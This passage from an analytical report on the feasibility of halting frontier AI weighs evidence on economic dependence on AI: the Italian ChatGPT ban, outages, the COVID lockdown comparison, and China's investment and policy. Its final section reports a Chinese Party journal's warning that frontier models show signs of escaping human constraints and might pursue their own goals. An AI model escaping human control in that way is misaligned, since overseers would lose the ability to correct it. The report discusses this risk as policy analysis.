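Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely to release finished software in the first two business days of the ban, and then recovered. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers over four working days before and after the ban, and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to the chatbot's mistakes.

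Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ChatGPT ban, output in Italy (new projects, code changes and proposed changes) fell by 6.4%. Among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

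Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study's window was too short to catch the effect, but their own weekly figures make this doubtful. The largest fall, about 8%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The two teams used different comparison countries and measured output differently, one mostly by whether a developer did anything on a given day and the other by the number of actions. Either difference might explain why their results conflict, but nobody has settled which result is right.

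The ban also did not cut off all access to AI. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply in Italy, and GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, kept working. Both would make the measured loss smaller than the loss from a complete shutdown.

These results are out of date because programmers now use AI far more heavily than they did in 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 developers to compare successive generations of coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50%, so much of the additional code did not result in more software.

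A gain of *g* disappears as a loss of *g* / (1 + *g*), because the loss is a share of the new, higher level. If developers fell straight back to their old output, code changes would drop by

1.8 / 2.8 = 64%

and projects by 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%. Either is several times the 6.4% that Bonabi and colleagues found for Italy. The calculation assumes that developers have neither forgotten how to work without AI nor learned anything lasting from it.

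### Outages

AI services fail often enough to provide many small experiments. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025. Of these, 709 occurred at 17 developers of AI models, affected programmers, and lasted between one and 24 hours. At least one of those 709 was under way during 2,215 of the 15,600 hours Wu studied, or 14% of the time.

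Wu used the registry to study people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that records both when someone releases a new program and what existing programs do. If an outage stops new releases but not trades, people need AI to build the programs but not to run them.

The results fit that pattern. The figures below show the number of accounts releasing a new trading program after an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, relative to a normal level of 1.

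| Day | Releases relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, a loss of roughly 0.6 of an ordinary day's releases. The second dip probably reflects programs that were at an earlier stage when the outage began. The rebound on the last day suggests that developers delayed some work rather than abandoning it, but the interval for that day includes no change.

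Most trading by existing programs continued as usual. One common strategy, which profits from price differences between exchanges, ran at 99% of its normal level during outages. This makes sense because such programs must act within milliseconds, while a request to an AI model takes seconds. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell sharply, but the fall did not clearly begin and end with the outages, and Wu could not establish its cause.

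This supports the expectation that a shutdown would leave AI-written software running but slow the work of extending it. However, Wu can't see which tools each trader uses, and these traders are not typical programmers.

Nor can anyone scale the result up to a halt. Wu's model implies that each extra hour of outage lowers same-day releases by about 5%, so a full day would bring them down to

0.67³ ≈ 0.30

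of normal. Stretched to the length of the June suspension, the same formula would predict practically no releases at all. Long before then, people would have switched tools or gone back to writing code themselves.

Outages have also affected stock trading. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared 21 complete ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also found less trading during outages, especially in the shares of companies with fresh news.

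Lower trading activity isn't necessarily a loss. In He's data, share prices swung about 9% less during outages, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. He's explanation is that ChatGPT, when available, leads many small investors to make similar trades. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, find that AI makes prices more informative in the long run. But if He's explanation is right, a count of the trades that didn't happen would record an improvement as damage.

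### People who go without AI for a study

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who went without chatbots for four working days at the researchers' request. They kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. One worked overtime to keep up, and a junior developer admitted to being unable to catch a bug alone. However, some participants got better help from colleagues than from the chatbot, or felt they understood their own work better.

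Ten people are too few to show how common any of this is. They also knew the chatbots would be back within days, so waiting made sense. During a halt with no end date, they would have had to learn the task, pay someone else to do it or give it up.

People who depend most on AI may never join such a study. One of the ten participants said she would have refused if she had had a coding assignment that week. In August 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI, began a larger experiment comparing developers' work with and without AI, but so many developers declined to work without it that METR considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). These refusals are evidence of dependence, or at least of a strong preference. Because people who refuse are left out, experiments with volunteers probably understate how disruptive a shutdown would be.

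Some benefits of AI can outlast access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. They kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned the assistant's methods. Users may learn much less from an AI agent that writes whole programs.

### What to record at the next outage

The next long outage could give a much better measure of dependence on AI if companies recorded what happened to the work their models normally do. For example, a company whose model normally handles 1,000 customer requests a day could record what happened to those requests when the model failed for a day.

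| What happened to the requests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI model handled them | 600 | 60% |
| Staff handled them without AI | 150 | 15% |
| They waited until the model came back | 200 | 20% |
| Nobody ever handled them | 50 | 5% |

The share of work that stopped is 25%, counting both the requests that waited and those that nobody handled. That describes the loss of one supplier. In a shutdown, the 600 requests that moved to another model would also need a person. If the staff were already working as fast as they could, they would still handle only 150, and 85% of the work would stop. If they could take on the same proportion of the extra requests as of the first 400, they would handle

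150 / 400 = 37.5%

and 62.5% would stop. An outage that looks tolerable can therefore hide a much larger dependence on frontier AI as a whole.

Recovery time needs two measurements. The first is the time from the model's failure until work returns to normal without it. The second is the time from the model's return until the company clears its backlog. Only the first is very informative about a shutdown, in which the model would not come back. Short outages rarely provide that measurement, because service returns before anyone has finished adapting.

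Companies could get most of these numbers from their own logs, and a registry like Wu's could supply the start and end times. Outages that affect several developers at once deserve the most attention because they most resemble a shutdown.

The trend across outages would matter more than any single outage. As switching between models gets easier, a smaller share of work should stop during an outage. If staff can also do less of their work without AI than before, each outage will look less harmful while a shutdown of all frontier models becomes more disruptive.

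## Do COVID-19 lockdowns disprove an economic limit on halting?

In the spring of 2020, governments closed shops, restaurants and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Output in the second quarter fell by 9% in the United States and almost 20% in the United Kingdom. The two leading AI developers' revenue is less than 0.4% of US GDP, and even the highest estimate of AI investment is about 3%. Some people who favor a halt conclude that the economic cost can't rule it out.

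They use the lockdowns as a counterexample to the claim that no government could give up more than a fixed share of GDP. If governments imposed a loss of 10% or more in 2020, any such limit must be higher than that. A halt to frontier AI would probably cost less, since even a shutdown might cost about 2.5% of GDP if substitutes are fairly good. AI's present size therefore can't by itself make a halt infeasible. This argument works only if governments really imposed the loss.

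### Output, jobs and aid in 2020

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) reported that US GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter. That is how much GDP would have fallen if it had kept shrinking at the same pace for a year. The fall in the quarter itself was much smaller:

1 − (1 − 0.314)^(1/4) ≈ 9%

The ONS, the United Kingdom's national statistics office, reported that GDP fell by 19.8% in the quarter, compared with 2.1% in the worst quarter of the 2008 recession. Part of the gap between Britain and America comes from how statisticians measure public services. A closed school counts as lost output even if the government still pays the teachers. In current prices, British GDP fell by 15.4%, according to the ONS's first estimate. The ONS (2025) acknowledges that revisions to the British figures for 2020 have been larger than usual, but none has changed the overall conclusion.

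American employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020). Unemployment rose from 4.4% to 14.7%, the highest since the series began in 1948, and would have been almost five points higher if interviewers had classified every absent worker correctly. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment lost 47% of their jobs.

Governments borrowed heavily to replace the lost income. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) adds up the extra spending and tax cuts that governments had announced by September 2021. The US total was $5.3 trillion. Each percentage below is more than a year of aid divided by one year's GDP, and the IMF warns against using these percentages to rank countries.

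| Country | First lockdown order | Fall in GDP, second quarter of 2020 | Extra spending and tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 19 (California) | 9% | 25.5% of GDP |
| United Kingdom | March 23 | 19.8% | 19.3% of GDP |
| France | March 17 | About 14% | 9.6% of GDP |

Governments made these decisions in days or weeks. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11. California ordered its lockdown eight days later, and nearly all other states followed within two to three weeks, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*. On March 27, Congress approved more than $1.5 trillion in aid, including $437 billion for unemployment insurance. Governors mostly relied on emergency powers they already had, much as the Commerce Department used existing export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

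### How much of the loss did governments impose?

Lockdowns are a counterexample only to the extent that governments caused the economic losses. Many people would have stayed home anyway, for fear of infection. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effects of lockdown orders and fear in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, using phone location data on customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses.

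They compared businesses in the same commuting zone (an area where people live and work) but under different rules. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island, for example, had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, did not. People on both sides faced roughly the same outbreak, so a larger fall in visits on the Illinois side would be due to the order.

Visits to businesses fell by 60% overall, but legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of that. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared visits with and without an order, the orders seemed to cut visits by about half. Accounting for local deaths reduced that estimate by a quarter, and comparing only businesses in the same commuting zone and week brought it down to about 7%.

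Other patterns in the data suggest that fear mattered more than law. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect. Customers avoided large, busy stores more than small ones in the same industry. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about as much as the orders had reduced them. In a follow-up, Goolsbee and Syverson found effects of about 8% both when states lifted orders in the summer of 2020 and when some reimposed them the next winter.

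The method can miss part of an order's effect, though. If the Illinois order convinced people in Iowa that the virus was dangerous, visits would fall on both sides of the border, and the comparison would attribute the fall to fear rather than to the order. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing* suggests that households may well treat an order as a sign of danger. Goolsbee and Syverson call their estimate an upper bound, but only because customers crossing the border to shop would exaggerate the effect, and they found no sign of that. Their data also leave out factories, which have no customer visits to count.

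Studies that compare countries find a larger effect from lockdowns. Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), at the IMF, used data on people's movements in 128 countries and found that lockdowns and voluntary caution contributed almost equally to the recession. Voluntary caution mattered more in rich countries, where more people could work from home or live on savings. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, compared 42 countries. In their analysis of changes over time, the strictness of lockdowns affected growth more than death rates did, although output partly recovered in the following quarter. These studies can capture nationwide effects that Goolsbee and Syverson miss, but they are less able to separate the effects of a lockdown from those of the outbreak that prompted it.

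The disagreement matters a great deal for the counterexample. The loss that governments imposed is roughly

imposed loss = total fall in GDP × share due to orders

The results below hold if the fall in US GDP had the same mix of causes as the fall in visits, jobs or movement.

| Basis for the share | Share due to orders | Imposed loss in the US, second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson, customer visits | 7 of 60 points, or 12% | About 1% of GDP |
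| Caselli and colleagues, people's movements | At most about half | Up to 4.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues, employment, as cited by Goolsbee and Syverson | 60% | About 5.4% |

An imposed loss of 5% would still be larger than most estimates for an AI halt, but a loss of 1% would be about the same as the estimated first-year loss from a training ban and smaller than the loss from a shutdown. On Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate, the American lockdowns barely support the claim that governments have deliberately given up more than an AI halt would cost.

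Supporters of the argument can reply that governments didn't know this at the time. They closed businesses without a reliable estimate of how many customers would have stayed away anyway, and they accepted the blame for the whole recession, which is good evidence of what frightened politicians will risk.

However, fear also made the orders easier to impose. A restaurant owner with no customers loses little when ordered to close. An AI developer would still have customers when ordered to halt, unless some disaster had already scared them away, so it would have far more reason to fight the order.

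### Why lockdowns were easier to impose

COVID-19 was killing people nearby, and the news reported the deaths every day. Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses fell further in counties with more deaths, even within the same commuting zone. The danger from frontier AI is mostly a prediction about models that don't exist yet, and experts disagree about it. A government that ordered a halt today would be asking people to accept a definite loss to prevent harm that might never happen.

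A disaster could change that. The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) predicted in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that governments would restrict AI severely if a company's system killed many people, because the public would have someone to blame. The precedent is nuclear power, which American regulators restricted heavily after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. One reader added that such rules are easier to pass than spending on pandemic preparedness, because voters notice lost growth less than public spending. Others doubted that the cause would be clear. If hackers, a badly secured system and an AI model were all possible causes, experts might argue for a year while the public lost interest.

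People also expected the closures to be short. In April 2020, 18.1 million of the 23.1 million unemployed Americans (78%) said they were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected to get their jobs back. Britain first promised to pay the wages of furloughed workers (employees sent home but kept on the payroll) for three months. A halt to frontier AI might have to last until researchers know how to make more capable models safe, and nobody can say when that will be. Engineers and construction workers who lost their jobs would have no reason to wait for them to come back, though far fewer people would be out of work than in 2020.

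Grocery stores, hospitals and power plants stayed open because governments exempted essential work from the closures. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders moved customers from restaurants and bars to food stores. A shutdown of AI would need similar exemptions for critical services, and these would raise the problems already described if the models themselves were dangerous.

Borrowing paid for much of the lost income. The $5.3 trillion in American aid was more than the roughly $4.1 trillion that the hyperscalers and Anthropic have committed to future leases, computing and other purchases, a figure that includes some double counting. The US government could therefore probably afford to buy the companies out of their contracts, but it could not make up for a stock market crash like the one Baker considers, in which shareholders lose $24 trillion. Voters might also object to paying some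 of the world's richest companies, though few objected to helping workers such as waiters. And a government can't count on interest rates being close to zero again, as they were in 2020.

The most important difference may be rivalry between countries. A country that locked down protected its own people even if its neighbors stayed open, and no country became a greater power by keeping its businesses open. A country that halts frontier AI alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, and its customers could switch to foreign models over the internet much more easily than people under lockdown could travel to businesses in another state. Governments in 2020 could therefore act without the kind of international agreement with inspections that an AI halt would probably need.

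### Why an AI halt could be easier

Lockdowns changed almost everyone's daily life. They separated families, kept children out of school and stopped people from attending funerals. A training ban would do none of this, and existing AI services would stay available.

Enforcing a training ban would also involve far fewer people. Police couldn't watch every household in 2020, and lockdowns worked largely because people chose to obey them. A training ban would apply to a few developers, chipmakers and data center operators. Barnett's proposed monitoring of large chip clusters would be intrusive for those companies, but it wouldn't restrict anyone's right to leave home.

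Most of the output lost in a lockdown was also current output, such as meals, flights and dental care, and the loss immediately reduced people's incomes. Much of the cost of a training ban would instead be lost future growth.

These advantages mostly disappear in a shutdown, which would take away services that people already use. But even a shutdown would leave people free to go to work and meet each other. Governments probably imposed more hardship with the lockdowns of 2020 than any halt to AI would cause at its present level of use.

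A training ban could still face more organized resistance than a lockdown, even if it angered the public less, because a few AI companies with a lot to lose can organize more easily than millions of restaurant owners and workers.

### Duration and backlash

Governments found restrictions harder to repeat than to introduce. Nearly every American state issued a lockdown order or advisory in the spring of 2020. Infections in the United States reached a new peak the following winter, but Goolsbee and Syverson list just seven states that reimposed broad restrictions, in less strict language than before. Wisconsin isn't on the list because its supreme court had struck down the original order, which left the force of any new one in doubt. The IMF (2020) reported in October that some other countries were returning to lockdowns, but only partial ones.

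Weariness is only one explanation for why the second lockdowns were looser. By winter, doctors knew more about the virus, testing was better and the first vaccines were arriving, so a general closure was less useful. A government that halted AI might also find more precise rules as it learned more, so a looser second halt wouldn't necessarily be a failure.

China kept strict controls for much longer. Under its zero-COVID policy, officials tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns of whole districts or cities. In late November 2022, an apartment fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On December 7, the government dropped most of the rules, and the virus spread through the country within weeks.

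The protests were one of several causes. The economy was growing slowly, and local governments were struggling to pay for constant testing. The Omicron variant also spread so easily that the same restrictions prevented fewer infections than before. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which cause was decisive.

Algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed limit on training runs much as Omicron weakened China's restrictions. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would affect more and more companies. A halt could therefore become more burdensome just as the public grew tired of it.

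China's experience gives some support to both sides. It shows that even a government under little electoral pressure may be unable to keep up a costly restriction forever. But the policy lasted almost three years, far longer than the pauses of a few months that some AI researchers have proposed. It also ended suddenly, and a government that lifted an AI halt over two weeks might have no safety rules ready for the training runs that followed.

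The pandemic also came up in replies to Katja Grace, who argues that a first pause would make a second one easier. One reader doubted this, because the political fights over pandemic measures may have left countries no better prepared than they were in 2020. This reader thought a first attempt helps only if people believe afterwards that it worked, was fair and was worthwhile. Opponents of pandemic measures have also had years to organize. Another reader answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's lives, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. A third thought that a pause at a time of low risk could backfire, and put the chance that an early pause helps a later one at about 50%.

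The record from 2020 and 2021 suggests the claim holds for administration but is weaker for consent. Once governments had built systems for paying people, they used them repeatedly. Britain extended its furlough scheme several times, until September 2021, and Congress passed further large aid packages in December 2020 and March 2021. Restrictions on behavior came back in fewer places and in weaker forms. A first AI pause would likewise leave behind chip registers and trained inspectors, which would make a second pause quicker to carry out. Whether voters and legislators agreed to a second pause would depend on how they remembered the first.

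### What kind of limit remains

Comparing AI's share of GDP with the fall in 2020 ignores time. A rough measure of the burden that people feel is

burden = yearly loss × years × (1 − share compensated)

Before compensation, a 9% loss that lasts a quarter of a year comes to

9% × 0.25 ≈ 2.3% of a year's GDP

A halt that costs 1% of GDP a year would pass that total in its third year, or sooner if the yearly cost grew because the economy missed out on more and more progress. A halt can therefore seem much less costly than a lockdown at the start and still become the larger burden. Compensation reduces the losses that workers and companies feel, but taxpayers have to cover it later, so the formula makes governments that borrow look better than they should.

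People accept a burden when they think the danger is worse than the burden. That belief can change within days, as it did in March 2020, while AI's share of GDP hardly changes in that time. In the weeks after a deadly accident, a government might be able to impose a halt that costs 5% of GDP for three months, but in a calm year it might fail to impose one that costs 1%, especially if the halt had no end date and those who lost money weren't compensated.

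The lockdowns therefore rule out any fixed limit below the loss governments imposed in 2020, somewhere between 1% and 5% of GDP in the United States. There could still be a limit that depends on how dangerous people think AI is, how long the halt lasts and who pays for it.

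## How dependent on AI are China's economy and state?

A halt agreed between the United States and China fails if either country refuses, so American indicators alone can't show whether the window is open. The chance of an agreement can't exceed the chance that the more reluctant country accepts:

P(both accept) ≤ the smaller of P(US accepts) and P(China accepts)

If the United States has a 60% chance of accepting a deal and China has a 10% chance, the chance that both accept is at most 10%. Raising the American figure to 90% does not change that limit. If governments refuse because AI is entrenched in their countries, the limit depends on the country where it is more entrenched.

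Governments also refuse for other reasons. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ruled out "brakes" on AI and cooperation with China, saying the United States was "leading by a lot". Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* see distrust as the main obstacle. The two governments' probabilities of accepting also affect each other, since one may accept only because it believes the other will.

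### Investment and revenue

The largest Chinese investors in AI are Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026) puts capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 at 81.4 billion yuan for Tencent, more than six times the year-earlier figure, and 50.5 billion for Alibaba, up 60%. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish these figures. According to press reports collected in 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026), it was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027.

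The government's own AI spending is harder to find, but Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that it would be up to 400 billion yuan that year. The table shows each amount as a share of China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan.

| Investor | Basis | Yuan a year | Share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Third quarter of 2026, times four | 326 billion | 0.23% |
| Alibaba | Third quarter of 2026, times four | 202 billion | 0.14% |
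| ByteDance | Top of the reported range for 2026 | 470 billion | 0.34% |
| Government | Forecast for 2025 | 400 billion | 0.29% |
| Total | | 1.4 trillion | 1.0% |

The three companies' combined spending is about 0.7% of China's GDP. The four American hyperscalers' spending, also measured gross and worldwide, is about 2.5% of US GDP. The Chinese total leaves out telecom operators and smaller firms, and the government's share may overlap with company spending that the government subsidizes.

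Multiplying one quarter's spending by four is also risky here. Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, about a third more than the 50.5 billion it spent in the third (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Tencent paid 63.6 billion yuan in cash for capex, well below its capex figure of 81.4 billion (中财网, 2026, *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号*). Using the cash figure would lower the total by about 0.05% of GDP.

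Revenue is much smaller. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter, an annual rate of a little over $10 billion. Anthropic alone takes in more than six times as much. Alibaba's model laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on sales of 4.4 billion. As in the United States, most of the money depends on future sales. Some of the money is American. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated a $29.6 billion loan that ByteDance lined up in September, so a halt in China would also worry banks in New York.

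### Adoption and official targets

More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by mid-2026, up from 515 million a year earlier, according to the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the newer figure as an estimate. CNNIC puts the adoption rate at over 50%, which must be a share of the whole population of 1.4 billion, not only of internet users.

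Most of this use looks light. 央广网's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026) reports CNNIC's finding that 76% of users ask the AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

The Chinese government wants much deeper use of AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, the State Council tells every province and ministry to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document doesn't specify whether that rate is a share of people, households or firms. The rate also counts devices together with agents, so officials might reach 70% largely through people buying new phones.

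CNNIC says over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. In August a vice minister of industry said that AI was "largely integrated" across the whole chain from research to maintenance, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), another Xinhua report. Both statements can be true if AI is used at every stage of production somewhere but most factories don't have it. For energy, the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) promises research platforms and training bases, neither of which would show whether the grid could run without AI.

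AI Plus is also part of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for that plan, published in October 2025, called for fully implementing AI Plus and strengthening AI governance. Plans for individual sectors followed, and in June 2026 the State Council made AI in farming a main goal of its agricultural plan. *Intelligent everything*, an analysis by the Australian research center USSC, traces the policy to a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Giving up after working toward that goal for so long would hurt the leadership politically.

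These plans mostly aim to spread the use of AI, however, and China could meet many of their targets with the models it already has. Shutting down existing models would wreck AI Plus, but a ban on training new ones would threaten it less than it would threaten American investors, who are paying for models that don't exist yet.

### Military use

China publishes a total defense budget but no figure for military AI, so researchers count procurement notices instead. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or about 1% of the announced defense budget. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), collected 2,857 AI-related award notices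 from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won at least two awards declared no state ownership, so the military's suppliers now include many ordinary technology companies.

The two counts can't be used to measure growth, because their periods and methods differ. Most of the contracts, like the drones in the Pentagon's budget, have little to do with frontier models. Reuters found about a dozen more relevant tenders from 2025, which name DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. An army that runs its own copy of a model can't lose it through a dispute with the supplier, as the Pentagon lost Claude.

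None of these counts include secret contracts, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40% to 90% more on its military than it announces. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how much harder research on China has become. If the number of notices fell, secrecy would be a more likely reason than a drop in contracts.

### How far to trust the figures

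Chinese reports often list forecasts alongside results. CNNIC's list of achievements, for example, includes more than 100,000 humanoid robots that makers are expected to produce by the end of 2026. Reports can also define categories broadly. CNNIC reports that 38.7% of internet users had recently bought "smart hardware" online, but it counts phones and tablets in that category. Under the plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials will select 1,000 "benchmark" enterprises, and visitors who see only those will overestimate the rest.

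Local officials have a reason to exaggerate, because their careers depend partly on meeting targets. The economists Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) compared local output figures with tax records, which are harder to inflate, and concluded that official figures had overstated China's yearly growth by 1.7 percentage points between 2008 and 2016. Local governments can also build data centers and leave them idle, which raises investment and capacity figures without making anyone dependent on AI. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused.

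Outsiders can check some of the numbers against records kept for other purposes.

| Figure | Possible check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company capex | Audited filings, suppliers' sales | ByteDance and other private companies |
| Computing capacity | Chip imports and production, electricity use | Smuggled chips, computing rented abroad |
| Use by firms and local government | Public tenders, cloud companies' revenue | Models that users run themselves |
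| Military use | Procurement notices | Secret contracts |

Electricity shows how such a check works. CNNIC puts China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second), up 177% in a year. One of Nvidia's H100 chips delivers about a thousandth of an exaflop at the precision Chinese statistics normally use, so the total equals roughly 2.2 million H100s. With its share of servers and cooling, each needs about 1.4 kilowatts:

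2.2 million × 1.4 kW ≈ 3 gigawatts

Running all year, the chips would use about 27 terawatt-hours, less than 0.3% of China's electricity. That is too little to detect in the national total, but it should be visible in the provinces where the data centers cluster. If those provinces used far less power than expected, the chips would either be idle or not exist.

### What differs from the United States

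Chinese households have less to lose from a fall in AI shares. A central bank survey in 2019 found that urban families held about 59% of their assets in housing and just over 1% directly in shares. 金融界 reports that Tencent and Alibaba have together lost 5 trillion in market value since October 2025, which is about $640 billion if the figure is in Hong Kong dollars. Foreigners bore part of that loss, since both companies' shares trade outside the mainland and Tencent's largest shareholder is Dutch. A fall in share prices should therefore reduce household spending much less in China than American forecasters fear it would in the United States. Families who have already lost money on housing might still resent a further slowdown in growth.

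It is also unclear how much benefit China would give up. In ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry. Jiang was writing mainly about the United States, but China has spent less, and there is no obvious reason why it would have gained more.

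Foreign export controls make chips scarcer in China. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that new controls might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing and investment. Its cloud business now expects to grow by 30% to 45% next fiscal year, less than the 50%-plus the market had expected. The scarcity slows China's growing dependence on AI, but it also pushes Chinese companies to build their own chip industry. Alibaba says its own chips will be able to train very large models from early 2027, and Tencent expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips eventually. A domestic chip industry would have a stake in AI's growth. It would also make Barnett's chip tracking harder, because inspectors would have to enter factories in China instead of counting exports.

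Cheaper domestic chips could also make capex a misleading measure of China's dependence on AI. Both companies expect their spending to fall starting in 2028, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent will use what it builds to keep training new models. China could depend on AI far more in 2029 than in 2027 while spending a smaller share of GDP on it.

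Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and AI Plus encourages them to. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that security teams can inspect such models and adapt them for defense. As with critical services, users who keep their own copies are safer under a training ban but harder to cut off in a shutdown. These copies also generate no sales and few records, so revenue understates how much China uses AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, but limits now would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

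Judging by investment and household wealth, the United States looks more entrenched in AI than China. China may be more entrenched politically, because its leaders have made AI a national goal, but the figures above don't measure political entrenchment.

### Could a one-party state stop more easily?

One view is that China could stop developing frontier AI more easily because its leaders don't need a majority in a contested legislature and don't face super PACs. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and within a few months it had destroyed an industry worth about $100 billion, despite the losses to investors and employees.

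The ban on Bitcoin mining that same year is a closer precedent, because mining also requires large numbers of specialized chips in power-hungry buildings. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to almost zero in July. By January 2022 it was back to about 21%, apparently because miners were operating in secret, and much of the rest of the industry had moved to other countries, including the United States. So the government could impose a stop within weeks, but it couldn't fully enforce the ban, and mining continued worldwide. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, though local officials who wanted the investment might help conceal it.

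The opposite view is that the party itself is the main interest behind AI. Giving up tutoring and Bitcoin did little harm to its own plans, but it counts on AI for growth, military strength and governing. No opposition party, court or free press could push the leadership to reconsider, and officials who have promised their superiors more AI have little reason to report its dangers. Zero-COVID lasted as long as it did partly for similar reasons. A halt that depends on a few leaders could also end as abruptly as it began, and American negotiators would worry that no one inside China could expose cheating.

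Both views can be right. China's leadership may be less likely than Washington to decide on a halt, but if it did, it could probably act faster. The indicators used for the United States are of little help in judging how likely that decision is, because China has no equivalent of a roll-call vote or a lobbying report.

### Official statements on AI risk

Chinese leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. On November 16 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that, in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

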